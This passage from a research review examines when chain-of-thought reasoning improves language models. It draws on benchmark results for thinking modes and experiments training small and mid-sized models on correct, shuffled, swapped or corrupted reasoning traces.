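Suppose the question asks for the birthday of someone about whom the model knows nothing. Then I = 0 and m = 365, and the model will be wrong at least 88% of the time, however long it thinks. (The bound is loose, since a random guess would be wrong 99.7% of the time.)

The theorem sets an upper limit but doesn't determine how close a quick answer comes to it. GPT-5 had evidently stored many facts that it failed to produce immediately, and a short reasoning trace was enough to recover them. Qwen3-8B probably never stored most of the facts in SimpleQA, so thinking couldn't recover them.

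To check this explanation, the team tested GPT-5 mini on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions that require hard-to-find information. With a search tool, more thinking raised the model's accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0%. Without one, its accuracy did not change, even though it wrote nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens. The result supports the explanation, although a model that thinks longer with a search tool may also search more.

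More thinking can also do harm by leading a model to guess. On SimpleQA, gpt-oss-20b gave more wrong answers at high effort than at low, and 95.0% of the new wrong answers were on questions it had declined at low effort. In one trace, it first wrote that a researcher had "maybe" received an honor in 2005. It then made up supporting details, treated the year as fairly certain, and gave a wrong answer, although nothing in the problem or its earlier steps justified that confidence.

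In *Same Context, Different Agents*, GPT-5.5 could have used tools to look at the data in one data analysis test, but it answered 78% of the tasks without them, even at high effort. Raising the effort from the default did not clearly change its accuracy.

### Judging other models' answers

Developers often use one model to grade the output of another. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, had small Qwen3 models pick the better of two answers, and showed them each pair in both orders. They also tried to improve the judges without thinking, by adding examples, combining several verdicts or supplying a rubric (a written list of criteria). These are the results for Qwen3-4B on three of the four categories:

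| Method | Computation | Chat Hard | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking off | 1× | 60.1% | 77.1% | 84.2% |
| Off, seven examples | 7–9× | 69.4% | 79.2% | 91.7% |
| Off, several verdicts combined | 3× | 61.7% | 77.8% | 84.5% |
| Off, rubric | 1.3× | 68.9% | 78.5% | 95.3% |
| Thinking on | 1.5–2.5× | 78.8% | 96.1% | 87.7% |

Chat Hard, which pairs answers that are hard to tell apart, is better evidence of a gain outside mathematics than the Reasoning category, which includes mathematics and code. Thinking added 18.7 points on Chat Hard. Seven examples added half as much and used about four times the computation, so total computation can't explain the gain. However, thinking lets the model perform more operations in sequence before it reaches a verdict, which examples and extra verdicts do not, so extra sequential computation could still explain the gain.

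Safety was the exception. Its rubrics defined a proper refusal, and Jayarao and colleagues suggest that judging safety mostly means applying such a policy. Thinking also barely helped a judge that was too weak. Qwen3-0.6B scored 44.5% on Chat Hard without thinking and 46.6% with it, both below chance.

### Theory of mind

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want or feel. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, used three tests of it. ToMBench covers many kinds of mental state, ToMATO is based on conversations between characters, and HiToM has stories with deception and beliefs nested up to four deep (what Anne thinks Bob thinks, and so on). Thinking helped on ToMBench and hurt on ToMATO:

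| Test | Qwen3-8B, off | Qwen3-8B, on | Qwen3-32B, off | Qwen3-32B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMBench | 67.4% | 72.9% | 75.4% | 77.5% |
| ToMATO | 70.5% | 64.8% | 73.2% | 71.4% |
| HiToM | 55.8% | 48.1% | 58.6% | 68.0% |

On HiToM, a test of nested beliefs, the smaller model did worse with thinking, and OpenAI's o3 fell from 83.8% at its lowest reasoning effort to 69.3% at its highest. This is surprising because written steps would seem to help a model keep track of who knows what.

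Gong and colleagues argue that long reasoning leads models to wrong answers on these stories. When they stopped Qwen3-8B after 1,500 thinking tokens and made it answer, it scored 70.6%, far better than with unrestricted thinking or none. But the output limit may be a simpler explanation. The team limited most models to 2,048 tokens, and DeepSeek-R1's errors on HiToM cluster between 8,000 and 10,000 characters, roughly that length, so some of these traces may have been cut off before the model answered. Forcing an earlier answer would fix that problem too, so the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

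The team also suspected that thinking models match the story against the multiple-choice options instead of working out the answer. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B in thinking mode did much better on HiToM when the team removed the options, which supports this.

### Sentiment, spelling and predicting people

Huang and Wang (2026), in *Task Complexity Matters*, compared sentiment tasks with different numbers of labels. They switched thinking on and off in seven models and measured F1, a score out of 100 that penalizes both missed labels and false ones. These are the changes when the prompt contained no examples:

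| Task | Lowest | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 2 labels | −0.9 | +2.1 | +0.5 |
| Product reviews, 5 labels | −10.2 | +12.2 | +0.5 |
| Online comments, 27 emotions | −6.1 | +16.0 | +4.3 |

The paper's abstract reports a drop of 19.9 points on film reviews, but that figure compares two separate models, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3. Turning on thinking in a single model made little difference on film reviews, partly because every model already scored at least 94.8 without it. The gain on emotions is more convincing because six of the seven models improved. Magistral-24B improved the most, from a score of only 22.0 without thinking.

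Huang and Wang say that thinking models sometimes reason about a small complaint in a favorable review until they change its label, but that weighing small cues helps them tell disappointment from sadness. They based this on reading outputs and did not test it by editing the traces. The number of labels is also an imperfect measure of difficulty, because the three sets of texts come from different sources.

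Spelling tasks are awkward for language models because they often process several letters as a single token. In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3.6-27B whether strings were palindromes. With no examples in the prompt, thinking raised its accuracy from 91.9% to 95.5%. With four examples, thinking lowered it from 95.2% to 88.6%, mainly because the model rejected more real palindromes. Gemma4-31B did about equally well with and without thinking on the four easiest tasks. Larni and colleagues suggest that reasoning traces interfere with tasks a model can already do, but they did not test this. The idea also doesn't explain why thinking helped when there were no examples.

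Thinking did little to improve predictions about individual people. In *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), it changed accuracy by no more than two points when models predicted how individual survey respondents would answer. In *FoundationalASSIST* (2026), which used school exercises, the thinking version of Qwen3-80B was worse than the non-thinking version at predicting students' most common wrong answer (40.2% against 47.9%) but slightly better at judging which questions separate strong students from weak ones.

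### Which reasons researchers tested

Changes in this table are in percentage points, or F1 points for sentiment.

| Task | Effect of thinking | Likely reason | Evidence for the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard puzzles and mathematics | Qwen3-8B +33.7 | The model needs intermediate results | Conjecture in this study |
| Easy questions, 72 domains | +1.4 to +4.8 | Little room to improve | Follows from how the team chose the questions |
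| Single facts | GPT-5 +21.3, Qwen3-8B −0.5 | Thinking recovers stored facts but can't add new ones | Tested in part, with and without search |
| Linked facts | GPT-5 +50.3, Claude Sonnet 4 +2.4 | Steps connect the facts, and the model declines less | Declining measured, the rest conjecture |
| Judging close answers | Qwen3-4B +18.7 | Detailed comparison | Total computation ruled out, the rest conjecture |
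| Theory of mind | Qwen3-8B +5.5 on ToMBench, −5.7 on ToMATO | Long traces go wrong or run out of room | Shorter limits tested, cause still unclear |
| Sentiment, 2 labels | −0.9 to +2.1 | Scores already high, too much weight on minor points | High scores measured, the rest conjecture |
| Sentiment, 27 emotions | −6.1 to +16.0 | Weighing small cues | Conjecture |
| Palindromes | Qwen3.6-27B +3.6 or −6.6, depending on examples | Traces interfere with easy tasks | Conjecture |
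| Predicting survey answers | Within 2 points | The prompt lacks the needed information | Conjecture |

Another possible reason is that thinking lets a model fix its mistakes. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) compared thinking models of 3 to 9 billion parameters with ordinary models of similar size, and used GPT-4o to label the errors in their traces. On MATH-500, a set of math problems, thinking models reached the right answer in 40.8% of the traces that contained an error, compared with 17.8% for ordinary models. On LogiQA2, a logical reasoning test, ordinary models recovered more often (24.5% against 11.1%) and were also more accurate overall (58.4% against 54.1%).

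If this explanation is right, thinking helps with mathematics partly because valid steps replace invalid ones. But GPT-4o was given the correct answers while labeling, so it may have been more likely to flag errors in traces that reached wrong answers. The study also didn't test what happens when corrections are removed, so it can't show that the right answers depended on them.

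## Small models trained on valid, shuffled and swapped arithmetic solutions

Puduppully and colleagues applied the maze study's approach to school arithmetic. They trained small models that differed only in their training traces, which were correct, partly scrambled, taken from other problems, or absent. The problems were artificial, so a program could check every step the models wrote.

The models did well on short problems whatever traces they were trained on. On problems longer than any in training, only models trained on largely intact traces did much better than always answering zero.

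### A problem about manatees

The problems come from iGSM, a program that generates word problems in the style of GSM8K. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Physics of Language Models* to control everything a model saw in training. The version that Puduppully and colleagues used has at least 7 billion solution patterns, not counting differences in names and numbers, far too many for a small model to memorize.

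Here is one of the problems, in simpler wording:

- Each manatee has as many salivary glands as each salt marsh has manatees.
- Each manatee has 18 ilea. (The ileum is part of the intestine.)
- Each estuary has 2 walruses.
- Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea.
- How many organs does each salt marsh have?

All arithmetic is modulo 23, meaning that only the remainder after division by 23 counts. This keeps the numbers between 0 and 22, so that the difficulty lies in the reasoning. The correct trace gives each quantity a letter and works it out from earlier ones:

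| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| w, ilea per manatee | stated in the problem | 18 |
| A, manatees per marsh | 3 + w = 3 + 18 | 21 |
| Q, salivary glands per manatee | A | 21 |
| m, organs per manatee | Q + w = 21 + 18 = 39 | 16 |
| z, organs per marsh | A × m = 21 × 16 = 336 | 14 |

The walruses don't affect the answer. The last two quantities don't appear in the problem before the question, so the model has to infer that ilea and salivary glands are both organs, and that it must multiply the number of organs in a manatee by the number of manatees in a marsh.

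The generator stores each problem as a dependency graph, with an arrow from one quantity to another if the second depends on the first. Here, arrows run from Q and w to m, and from A and m to z. A quantity with t incoming arrows (including one for any constant, such as the 3 in "3 more than") counts as max(1, t − 1) operations. The difficulty of a problem is the total number of operations over all the quantities needed for the answer. Each of the five quantities above counts as one operation, so this is a five-operation problem.

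### What the checker accepts

After converting a trace into a list of calculations, the checker tests four things:

1. Every symbol in a calculation has an earlier definition.
2. Each calculation uses exactly the quantities that the graph specifies.
3. The arithmetic is correct modulo 23.
4. The trace ends with the quantity that the question asks for.

A trace is valid if it passes all four. The checker compares the final answer with the correct one separately.

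The checker can reject a step that follows from the problem and earlier steps. If a trace calculated m as A + w instead of Q + w, it would fail the checker's second test, even though the problem says that A and Q are equal. The checker can also accept an invalid step, because it does not test how a step combines its quantities. In one trace, a model multiplied the number of crocodiles by the bones in a lizard, and the number of lizards by the bones in a crocodile. The trace passed, but the answer was wrong.

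### Four kinds of training

Each model had 124 million parameters and 12 layers, like the smallest GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The team trained each one from scratch on about 51 million problems with up to 15 operations. They then tested it on 4,096 new problems with up to 15 operations, and on five more sets of the same size, one each for problems with exactly 15, 20, 21, 22 and 23 operations.

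A random guess would be right about 4% of the time, but a model that always answered zero would score about 15%, because anything multiplied by zero is zero.

| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| 10% shuffled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| 30% shuffled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| 50% shuffled | 93.5% | 42.9% | 18.4% | 15.0% |
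| 75% shuffled | 83.1% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 100% shuffled | 66.6% | 4.8% | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| Swapped | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| No trace | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

Small differences in the last column mean little, because the clean model scored 58.0% at 23 operations the first time it was trained and 47.3% the second time.

### Swapped traces and short problems

To train the swapped model, the team paired each problem and its correct answer with the trace of another problem. In one test problem, each bass had 11 of one kind of bone, each shark had the same number of another kind, and the question was how many bones a shark has. The model wrote three lines about canned peas and canned broth that each came to 0, then correctly answered 11. For a problem about lizards in a newt enclosure, it wrote almost the same three lines and again answered correctly.

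The model trained on swapped solutions scored 81.7%, below the 87.6% scored by the model with no trace. The irrelevant text therefore did not help, and the 81.7% is weak support for the content-irrelevance claim. In the maze study, by contrast, training on swapped logs gave far better results than training without logs.

The average also understates how badly the swapped model did on longer problems, because nearly half of the problems in the mixed test had four operations or fewer. Short problems were common because the generator chose each problem's length by drawing two random numbers and using the smaller.

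| Operations | Clean | 30% shuffled | Swapped | No trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 6 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 89.2% | 96.9% |
| 8 | 100.0% | 99.6% | 66.4% | 84.6% |
| 10 | 100.0% | 95.4% | 36.6% | 58.2% |
| 12 | 100.0% | 89.8% | 33.9% | 40.9% |
| 15 | 98.8% | 74.9% | 19.9% | 24.7% |

About 85% of the swapped model's correct answers were on problems with seven operations or fewer. If the test had contained equal numbers of problems of each length from 1 to 15, the swapped model would have scored about 63% and the model with no trace about 71%.

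This fits the storage explanation. The model can probably do a few operations within its 12 layers, but for longer calculations it needs to store intermediate results, and it cannot do that in a trace from another problem. The amount of text does not seem to be the cause, because when the team swapped traces only between problems with the same number of operations, the model scored about the same as before, with 81.4% on the mixed test and 16.1% at 20 operations.

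Puduppully and colleagues suggest that swapped logs did so well on unfamiliar mazes because those mazes had a different structure but the same size, whereas longer arithmetic problems need more calculations in sequence. This explanation is plausible, but the two tasks differ in many other ways.

### Why a partly scrambled trace still works

To make a shuffled trace, the team took a percentage of the sentences from the beginning, shuffled all their tokens together, and left the rest of the trace intact. At 30%, this scrambled the first two of the five sentences in the manatee trace. Because the team always shuffled whole sentences, "10% shuffled" traces had about 21% of their tokens scrambled.

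A model trained on such traces learns to write a block of gibberish followed by ordinary calculations. The checker cannot parse the gibberish, so none of the model's traces can pass. The swapped model also scores zero for validity, but that is because its traces contain nothing about the problem, whereas most of the working in a 10% shuffled trace is correct.

The opening sentences are also the easiest to do without. The first quantity in a trace can't depend on an earlier one, so it is often a number copied from the problem, such as the 18 ilea. A model that can't read that sentence in its trace can still find the number in the problem. This probably explains why 10% shuffling didn't lower accuracy.

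Shuffling 30% of the sentences destroys some real calculations, and accuracy at 20 operations fell by almost half, to 43.5%. This was still much higher than the 18.0% with no trace, partly because most of the calculations remained readable and partly because the shuffled sentences could still contain numbers. In a problem about supermarkets, the model needed to start from 22, calculate 15 + 22 = 14 and then 22 + 14 = 13 (modulo 23), and use the 13 in its first readable sentence. The shuffled text contained 22, 14 and 13, and the model used the 13 correctly.

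In another problem, the model took a 5 from the block when it needed a 19. The readable calculations after that were arithmetically correct, but they relied on the wrong number, so the answer was 19 instead of 10. The storage explanation predicts this result when a written value is wrong.

The shuffling results are therefore weak evidence that content doesn't matter. They show that a trace can be useful even if part of it is unreadable. The near-zero scores at 75% and above are hard to interpret because those models usually never stopped generating text on the longest problems.

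### Right answers with invalid traces

Although the clean model was trained only on valid traces, many of its correct answers on longer problems came with invalid traces.

| | 15 operations | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, out of 4,096 | 4,047 | 3,410 | 2,376 |
| Right answers with an invalid trace | 20 | 256 | 750 |
| Share of right answers with an invalid trace | 0.5% | 7.5% | 31.6% |

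This is a serious problem for anyone who reads traces to check a model's work. At 23 operations, 384 of the 750 invalid traces looked fine on their own and failed only when the checker compared them with the problem. The other 366 had visible faults, and nearly all of those did not parse. In one, the model used a capital U when it had defined only a lowercase u. None of the 750 failed because of an arithmetic error.

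However, the result doesn't show that the model found its answers without using the trace. In one problem, the model needed to add 7 to the number of organs in an owl, but added it to the number of cells instead. Both were 0, so the result was the same. These were the reasons that the 384 less visible errors left the answer correct:

| What happened | Traces |
|---|---|
| The step used a wrong quantity but got the right value | 234 |
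| The step got a wrong value, later multiplied by zero | 119 |
| The wrong value reached the answer, but the answer still matched | 20 |
| The wrong value was never used again | 4 |
| Other, such as inventing a quantity | 7 |

In at least 357 of these traces, therefore, the error could not have changed the answer. They were bad derivations because the model had confused cells with organs, but most of them still contained the numbers it needed, so they could help it compute the answer.

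In the same counts, validity and accuracy were closely related. On problems with 23 operations, the answer was right after 93.7% of the valid traces and 31.8% of the invalid ones. This doesn't prove that valid steps caused the right answers, because easier problems make both more likely. But Puduppully and colleagues accept that the meaning of a trace seems to matter for generalization, because the clean model did much better than the swapped one on long problems.

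The 31.6% figure also depends on the model. Ye and colleagues reported that 76.8% of their model's solutions at 23 operations had both a valid trace and the right answer. Puduppully and colleagues used the same recipe but reached only 39.7%, which rose to 41.3% when they doubled the training. After the longer training, about 29% of right answers still had invalid traces.

More training has narrowed a similar gap on simpler tasks. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) found that when small models learned to compare and sort, right answers with wrong traces were most common partway through training and became rarer later.

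Some studies can't detect this gap because they count an answer as correct only if every step is also correct. Ye and colleagues scored their models this way. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) did the same for models with 100 million parameters trained on a related set of problems. This scoring is stricter, but it doesn't show how often a model got the right answer after a wrong step.

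### Valid steps that the problem does not need

Puduppully and colleagues trained another model on traces that calculated every quantity in the problem, including irrelevant ones such as the number of walruses. With 15 operations, this model scored 86.5%, below the clean model's 98.8%, but with 23 it scored 68.7%, above the clean model's 58.0%. A second run of this model scored 67.0% at 23 operations.

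One possible reason is that these longer training traces prepared the model for longer problems. Irrelevant steps about the right problem hurt performance far less than steps about the wrong problem.

The model also learned to calculate every quantity, including unnecessary ones. On problems with 15 operations, only 40.2% of its traces calculated just the necessary quantities, compared with 99.9% for the clean model. Ye and colleagues had taken solutions without unnecessary calculations as evidence that a model plans which quantities it needs. Puduppully and colleagues tested this by changing which quantity a problem asked for and leaving the rest of the text the same. Among the 20-operation problems that the clean model answered correctly, the share with unnecessary calculations rose from 0.4% to 3.7%. Most of the extra calculations led towards the answer to the original question. The clean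 model seems to have learned partly to follow a chain of calculations to its end, although more than 96% of these traces still contained no unnecessary calculations.

### When training teaches a model to ignore its steps

How does a model come to write about canned peas and answer a question about sharks? Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, studied a simpler case in which a model can either use a written step or skip it. They trained three-layer models on sequences of the form

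a × b − c → d − c → o,

with arithmetic modulo 97. For example, 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96. The model can find the last number by calculating d − c from its written step, or by going back to the question and calculating a × b − c. With clean data, both methods give the right answer.

The team replaced d with a random number in a share of the training examples but kept the final answers correct. After training, they changed d in the model's own trace to see whether the answer changed. When few training examples had a wrong d, the answer depended on the written d. Above a certain error rate, changing d hardly affected the answer, because the model had learned to calculate the answer directly from the question.

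Models kept using the step when error rates were low, even though ignoring it would have made them slightly more accurate on the training data. The team thinks this is because one operation is easier to learn than two. In support of this, models were more likely to keep using their steps when questions contained three operations instead of two.

Swapped traces are an extreme version of this. The written steps never help predict the answer, so training can only improve the model's ability to answer from the question alone. That works on short problems, but on long ones the model can't do the calculation internally and has no useful steps to work from.

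### Replacing the steps with dots

Valle and Reid (2026), in *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers*, tested even smaller models, with about 1 million parameters, on strings of nested brackets. The brackets represent a tree, with inner pairs as the branches of outer ones. In one task, the model has to give the opening brackets on the path to the deepest point, choosing the one furthest right if there is a tie. For the input `(([{}()]){()[][]})`, the answer is `(([(`. A trace reaches it by removing one pair at a time:

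1. `(([{}()]){[][]})`
2. `(([{}()]){[]})`
3. `(([{}()]){})`
4. `(([{}()]))`
5. `(([()]))`

The other task is to find the largest group of neighboring branches that have no branches of their own. Valle and Reid trained models with these traces, with no traces, and with traces whose content they had replaced with dots. They tested the models on tree shapes they had left out of training and averaged each score over ten training runs.

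| Task | Trees left out of training | No trace | Real trace | Dots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepest path | Middle depths | 80.5% | 98.0% | 4.3% |
| Deepest path | Greatest depths | 50.9% | 66.7% | 0.0% |
| Deepest path | Smallest depths | 39.6% | 21.6% | 0.0% |
| Largest group | Middle sizes | 85.8% | 97.1% | 29.1% |
| Largest group | Largest sizes | 23.9% | 62.2% | 0.0% |
| Largest group | Smallest sizes | 43.9% | 41.0% | 11.3% |

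Valle and Reid conclude that the content of the traces, not just the extra tokens, produced the gains. The comparison with dots supports this, but accuracy collapsed when the models wrote dots. If the dots had simply been useless, the models should have scored about as well as with no trace, as the swapped model roughly did in the arithmetic study. Writing dots must have interfered with the task in some way the experiment doesn't identify, so the comparison is not a clean test of whether extra computation can help.

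Real traces did not always help either. The models did better with no trace on the trees with the smallest depths, which needed many more steps than any in training. With traces, they answered 21.6% of these problems correctly, but 13.0 of those 21.6 percentage points followed an invalid trace. At middle depths, only 6.7 of 98.0 points did. A trace counted as valid only if every step exactly matched a step in the reference trace, so a trace that removed brackets in another sensible order would have been marked invalid.

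### Steps in a hidden dependency graph

In the arithmetic and bracket tasks, the rules stay the same from one problem to the next. Kothapalli, Fatahibaarzi and colleagues (2025), in *To Think or Not to Think*, gave models a new hidden rule each time and made them infer it from up to 39 worked examples. The problems consist of arbitrary symbols. From inputs x, the rule produces a chain of symbols y₁, y₂ and so on, the last of which is the answer:

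y_c = h_c(g_c(x, y₁, …, y_{c−1})).

Here g_c selects which earlier symbols the next one depends on, and h_c combines them. Some examples show the whole chain, and others show only the answer.

The largest model trained from scratch had about 730 million parameters. When all its training examples showed the steps, it reached about 93% accuracy on new rules if the examples in the prompt also showed steps, but 18% if they showed only answers. Training on a mixture of examples with and without steps raised the 18% to about 78%. The model had learned to work out the intermediate symbols even when the examples in the prompt showed only answers.

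When the inputs were longer than those in training, however, answering directly was about as accurate as reasoning first, because the models could not reliably write the steps they needed.

The team also fine-tuned ordinary language models on a version of the task that uses words. Each step joins the second halves of two words and moves every letter one place forward in the alphabet, so "abcdefgh" and "ijklmnop" become "fghinopq". The solutions had two intermediate words before the answer.

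| Model | Right answers | Share of right answers with both steps right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.4% | 4.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 15.5% | 36.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.5% | about 80% |

By this calculation, the largest model answered correctly in roughly 85% of cases when both steps were right, and 37% when at least one was wrong. Some wrong steps did not affect the answer, because the hidden rule does not always use both intermediate words.

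Kothapalli and colleagues did not corrupt the steps in the training examples, so these figures show only that correct steps and correct answers tend to occur together. They still complement the arithmetic results, because these models had already been trained on ordinary text and the task was new to them. None of the eight Qwen-based models they tested got any answers right before fine-tuning.

### What small models and artificial tasks leave untested

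Most of these models began with no knowledge of language or arithmetic. A model already trained on billions of pages may respond differently to bad training traces, either because they affect it less or because they damage abilities it already has. The maze study gives a reason to expect a difference, since swapped traces produced better results than correct ones in models trained from scratch but worse results in Qwen3-8B.

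Size also affects how much a model can do without writing out intermediate steps. Ye and colleagues found that models with more layers could solve longer problems, even when they had fewer parameters. The model trained on swapped solutions began to fail at around five operations, but a deeper one might manage more. A large model could therefore succeed on a school arithmetic test with irrelevant traces simply because the problems are short for a model of its size.

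Arithmetic modulo 23 also makes lucky errors unusually common, because two unrelated quantities often have the same value when there are only 23 possibilities, and zeros cancel many mistakes. In ordinary arithmetic, adding 7 to the wrong quantity would usually change the answer, so the 31.6% figure might be lower for similar problems with ordinary numbers.

Finally, the traces in these experiments have a fixed format and contain no corrections. Reasoning models can sometimes recover from an invalid step, but if an iGSM model trained on these traces wrote a 5 where it needed a 19, it could only continue from the 5.

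## A 32-billion-parameter model trained on wrong or reordered long solutions

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations: Structure, not content, is what matters!* (2025), Li, Cao and colleagues took a model that was already good at mathematics and trained it on long reasoning traces that they had corrupted in different ways.

Their results partly support this. Training on wrong answers or random digits reduced the model's accuracy much less than training on shuffled steps. But shuffling also breaks the logical links between steps, so it damages the reasoning as well as its layout. A later study found that accuracy fell steadily as better traces were replaced with ones that were wrong throughout.

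### The traces and the damage

The base model was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which normally writes short solutions. The team fine-tuned it on traces written by QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model. Training one model on another's output is called distillation. For the experiments with damaged traces, the team started with 4,618 traces for mathematics problems, all with the right final answer.

An example in the paper's appendix shows how a long trace differs from a short solution. The problem asks how many integers n make this a real number, with logarithms to base 10:

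√((log n² − (log n)²) / (log n − 3))

The short solution derives that n must be both greater than 1,000 and no greater than 100, dismisses the contradiction, and answers 100. The long trace substitutes x = log n, which turns the fraction into x(2 − x)/(x − 3), and tests a value in each interval. At n = 10, for example, the fraction is −1/2, so the numbers between 1 and 100 fail. This leaves n = 1 and the 900 integers from 100 to 999. The trace then rechecks the ends of the range and gives the correct answer, 901.

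Each training trace consists of a long section of thoughts like these, followed by a neat solution. Three kinds of damage left the steps in order:

- The team used the same number of traces with wrong final answers.
- They replaced some or all of the digits with random ones, which can produce lines such as 1 + 1 = 3.
- They removed keywords such as "wait" and "but", which often introduce a check or a change of direction.

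For the other kinds, they had a language model divide the thoughts into steps. They then shuffled the steps, deleted them, or replaced them with steps from traces for other problems, but didn't change the neat solution at the end. In the logarithm trace, shuffling might put the count of 900 before the tests that justify it.

These are the scores, in percent, on four sets of mathematics problems:

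| Training traces | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 84.8 | 16.7 | 67.5 | 47.6 | 54.2 |
| Correct | 89.2 | 40.0 | 77.5 | 58.5 | 66.3 |
| Wrong answers | 88.6 | 30.0 | 77.5 | 56.1 | 63.1 |
| All keywords removed | 86.6 | 33.3 | 77.5 | 54.4 | 63.0 |
| 70% of digits random | 85.6 | 30.0 | 77.5 | 54.8 | 62.0 |
| All digits random | 5.4 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
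| All steps shuffled | 81.8 | 23.3 | 70.0 | 49.1 | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted | 79.2 | 13.3 | 60.0 | 45.4 | 49.5 |
| All steps replaced | 77.0 | 10.0 | 50.0 | 41.1 | 44.5 |

The paper reports an average of 56.7 for the base model, but the base model's four scores average 54.2, so the table above uses the recomputed figure. With this correction, the model trained on shuffled steps, which averaged 56.1, did slightly better than the base model instead of slightly worse.

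The training set included problems from earlier AIME and AMC contests, so these tests measure how well the model handles familiar kinds of problem, not whether it can solve longer or harder problems than those in training.

### Which differences are large enough to trust

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 points. The model trained on correct traces solved twelve, and the model trained on wrong answers solved nine. That three-problem difference accounts for 2.5 of the 3.2 points between the two averages. The averages in the keyword experiment also varied for no clear reason. Removing 20% of the keywords gave an average of 62.3, removing 50% gave 65.9, and removing them all gave 63.0.

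The large losses from shuffled, deleted and replaced steps are more reliable, because they also appear on MATH-500 and OlympiadBench, which have many more problems. On OlympiadBench, correct traces raised the score by 10.9 points, wrong-answer traces by 8.5, and fully shuffled traces by only 1.5.

Training on correct traces raised the base model's average score by about 12 points. Traces with wrong answers kept most of that gain, about 73%, and traces in which 70% of the digits were random kept about 64%. Li and colleagues say that the content of individual steps has "minimal impact", but these losses are not negligible.

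The different kinds of damage also have no common scale. Shuffling or deleting only a third of the steps gave an average of 62.3, and replacing a third gave 63.7, about the same as for wrong answers. Structural damage was clearly worse only when it affected at least two thirds of the steps.

### Why 70% random digits did so little harm

The average fell from 62.0 to 2.7 when the share of random digits rose from 70% to 100%. A simple calculation suggests why. A random digit matches the original one time in ten, so at the 70% level the right digit still appears in a given place with probability

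0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37,

and each of the nine wrong digits appears with probability 0.07. The right digit is still by far the most likely. A model that already knows arithmetic can therefore learn from these traces and still prefer correct digits in its own. When every digit is random, all ten are equally likely, and training teaches the model to write nonsense.

This explanation is a conjecture, because Li and colleagues don't report how often the trained models wrote wrong digits themselves. It fits Wang and colleagues' finding that a model prompted with invalid reasoning still wrote valid steps. A score of 85.6% on MATH-500 would also be very hard to reach if most of the numbers in the model's own traces were wrong. The result at 70% therefore shows that a model can learn from traces full of bad arithmetic, without showing that it can solve problems when its own arithmetic is bad.

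The score of 2.7% is also hard to interpret because the model may have learned to write random final answers. The paper says that the neat solutions stayed intact when the team shuffled, deleted or replaced steps, but it doesn't say whether they stayed intact when the team used random digits.

### Shuffled steps are also invalid steps

If the count of 900 integers in the logarithm trace comes before any interval has been tested, it no longer follows from an earlier step. Shuffling can therefore make a step invalid without changing its wording. Replacing steps does more damage because it removes the meaning as well as the order. A model trained on fully replaced steps learns to write about other problems, much like the arithmetic models trained on swapped traces.

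The trained models reproduced this disorder. Models trained on shuffled steps began more than 92% of their answers with a word such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", although there was nothing yet to reconsider. Models trained on replaced steps sometimes wrote a "Case 2" without a "Case 1".

These models also provide evidence against two simple versions of the claim that the content of reasoning steps is irrelevant, namely that extra computation is enough to improve accuracy and that the usual wording is enough. On AIME, the model trained on fully shuffled steps wrote an average of 18,054 tokens, compared with 13,088 for the model trained on correct traces, and used more of the keywords that signal checking. It still scored only 23.3%, compared with 40.0% for the model trained on correct traces.

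The result for deleted steps is less clear. Deleting all the thoughts left only the neat solutions, and the model trained on them wrote about 500 to 600 tokens per problem. Its low score could come from shorter answers as well as from the missing reasoning. In a separate test, the team trained the base model on ordinary short solutions from NuminaMath, the collection that supplied the mathematics problems. Its average fell to 43.8, even lower than with replaced steps. This is the paper's best evidence that form matters, since the model did not learn to explore and check from short solutions.

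### What the model may have learned

Li and colleagues think that the base model already had enough mathematical knowledge, and that training taught it to organize a long solution, with checks and changes of approach. Two of their results support this. Training with LoRA, which updated fewer than 5% of the model's parameters, worked about as well as updating all of them. On OlympiadBench, the trained model did about as well as the base model did when given between 2 and 16 attempts at each problem and credited if any was right. The base model could evidently solve many of these problems some of the time.

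Another explanation is that traces with wrong answers still contain many valid steps, and the model learns from those. In the logarithm trace, every step could be correct until the last, which might count the integers from 100 to 999 as 899 instead of 900. The answer would be wrong, but the trace would still show how to solve the problem. Li and colleagues did not check how many steps in their wrong-answer traces were valid.

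Both explanations may be right, because the steps of a well-organized solution follow from one another. They lead to different predictions about traces that look like a normal solution but are wrong throughout.

### Wrong at the end or wrong throughout

Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tested traces of this kind in *Shape of Thought*. They trained models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on three types of solution: human-written ones, model-written ones with right answers, and model-written ones with wrong answers. Gemma-2-27B-IT, a Google model, wrote most of the traces.

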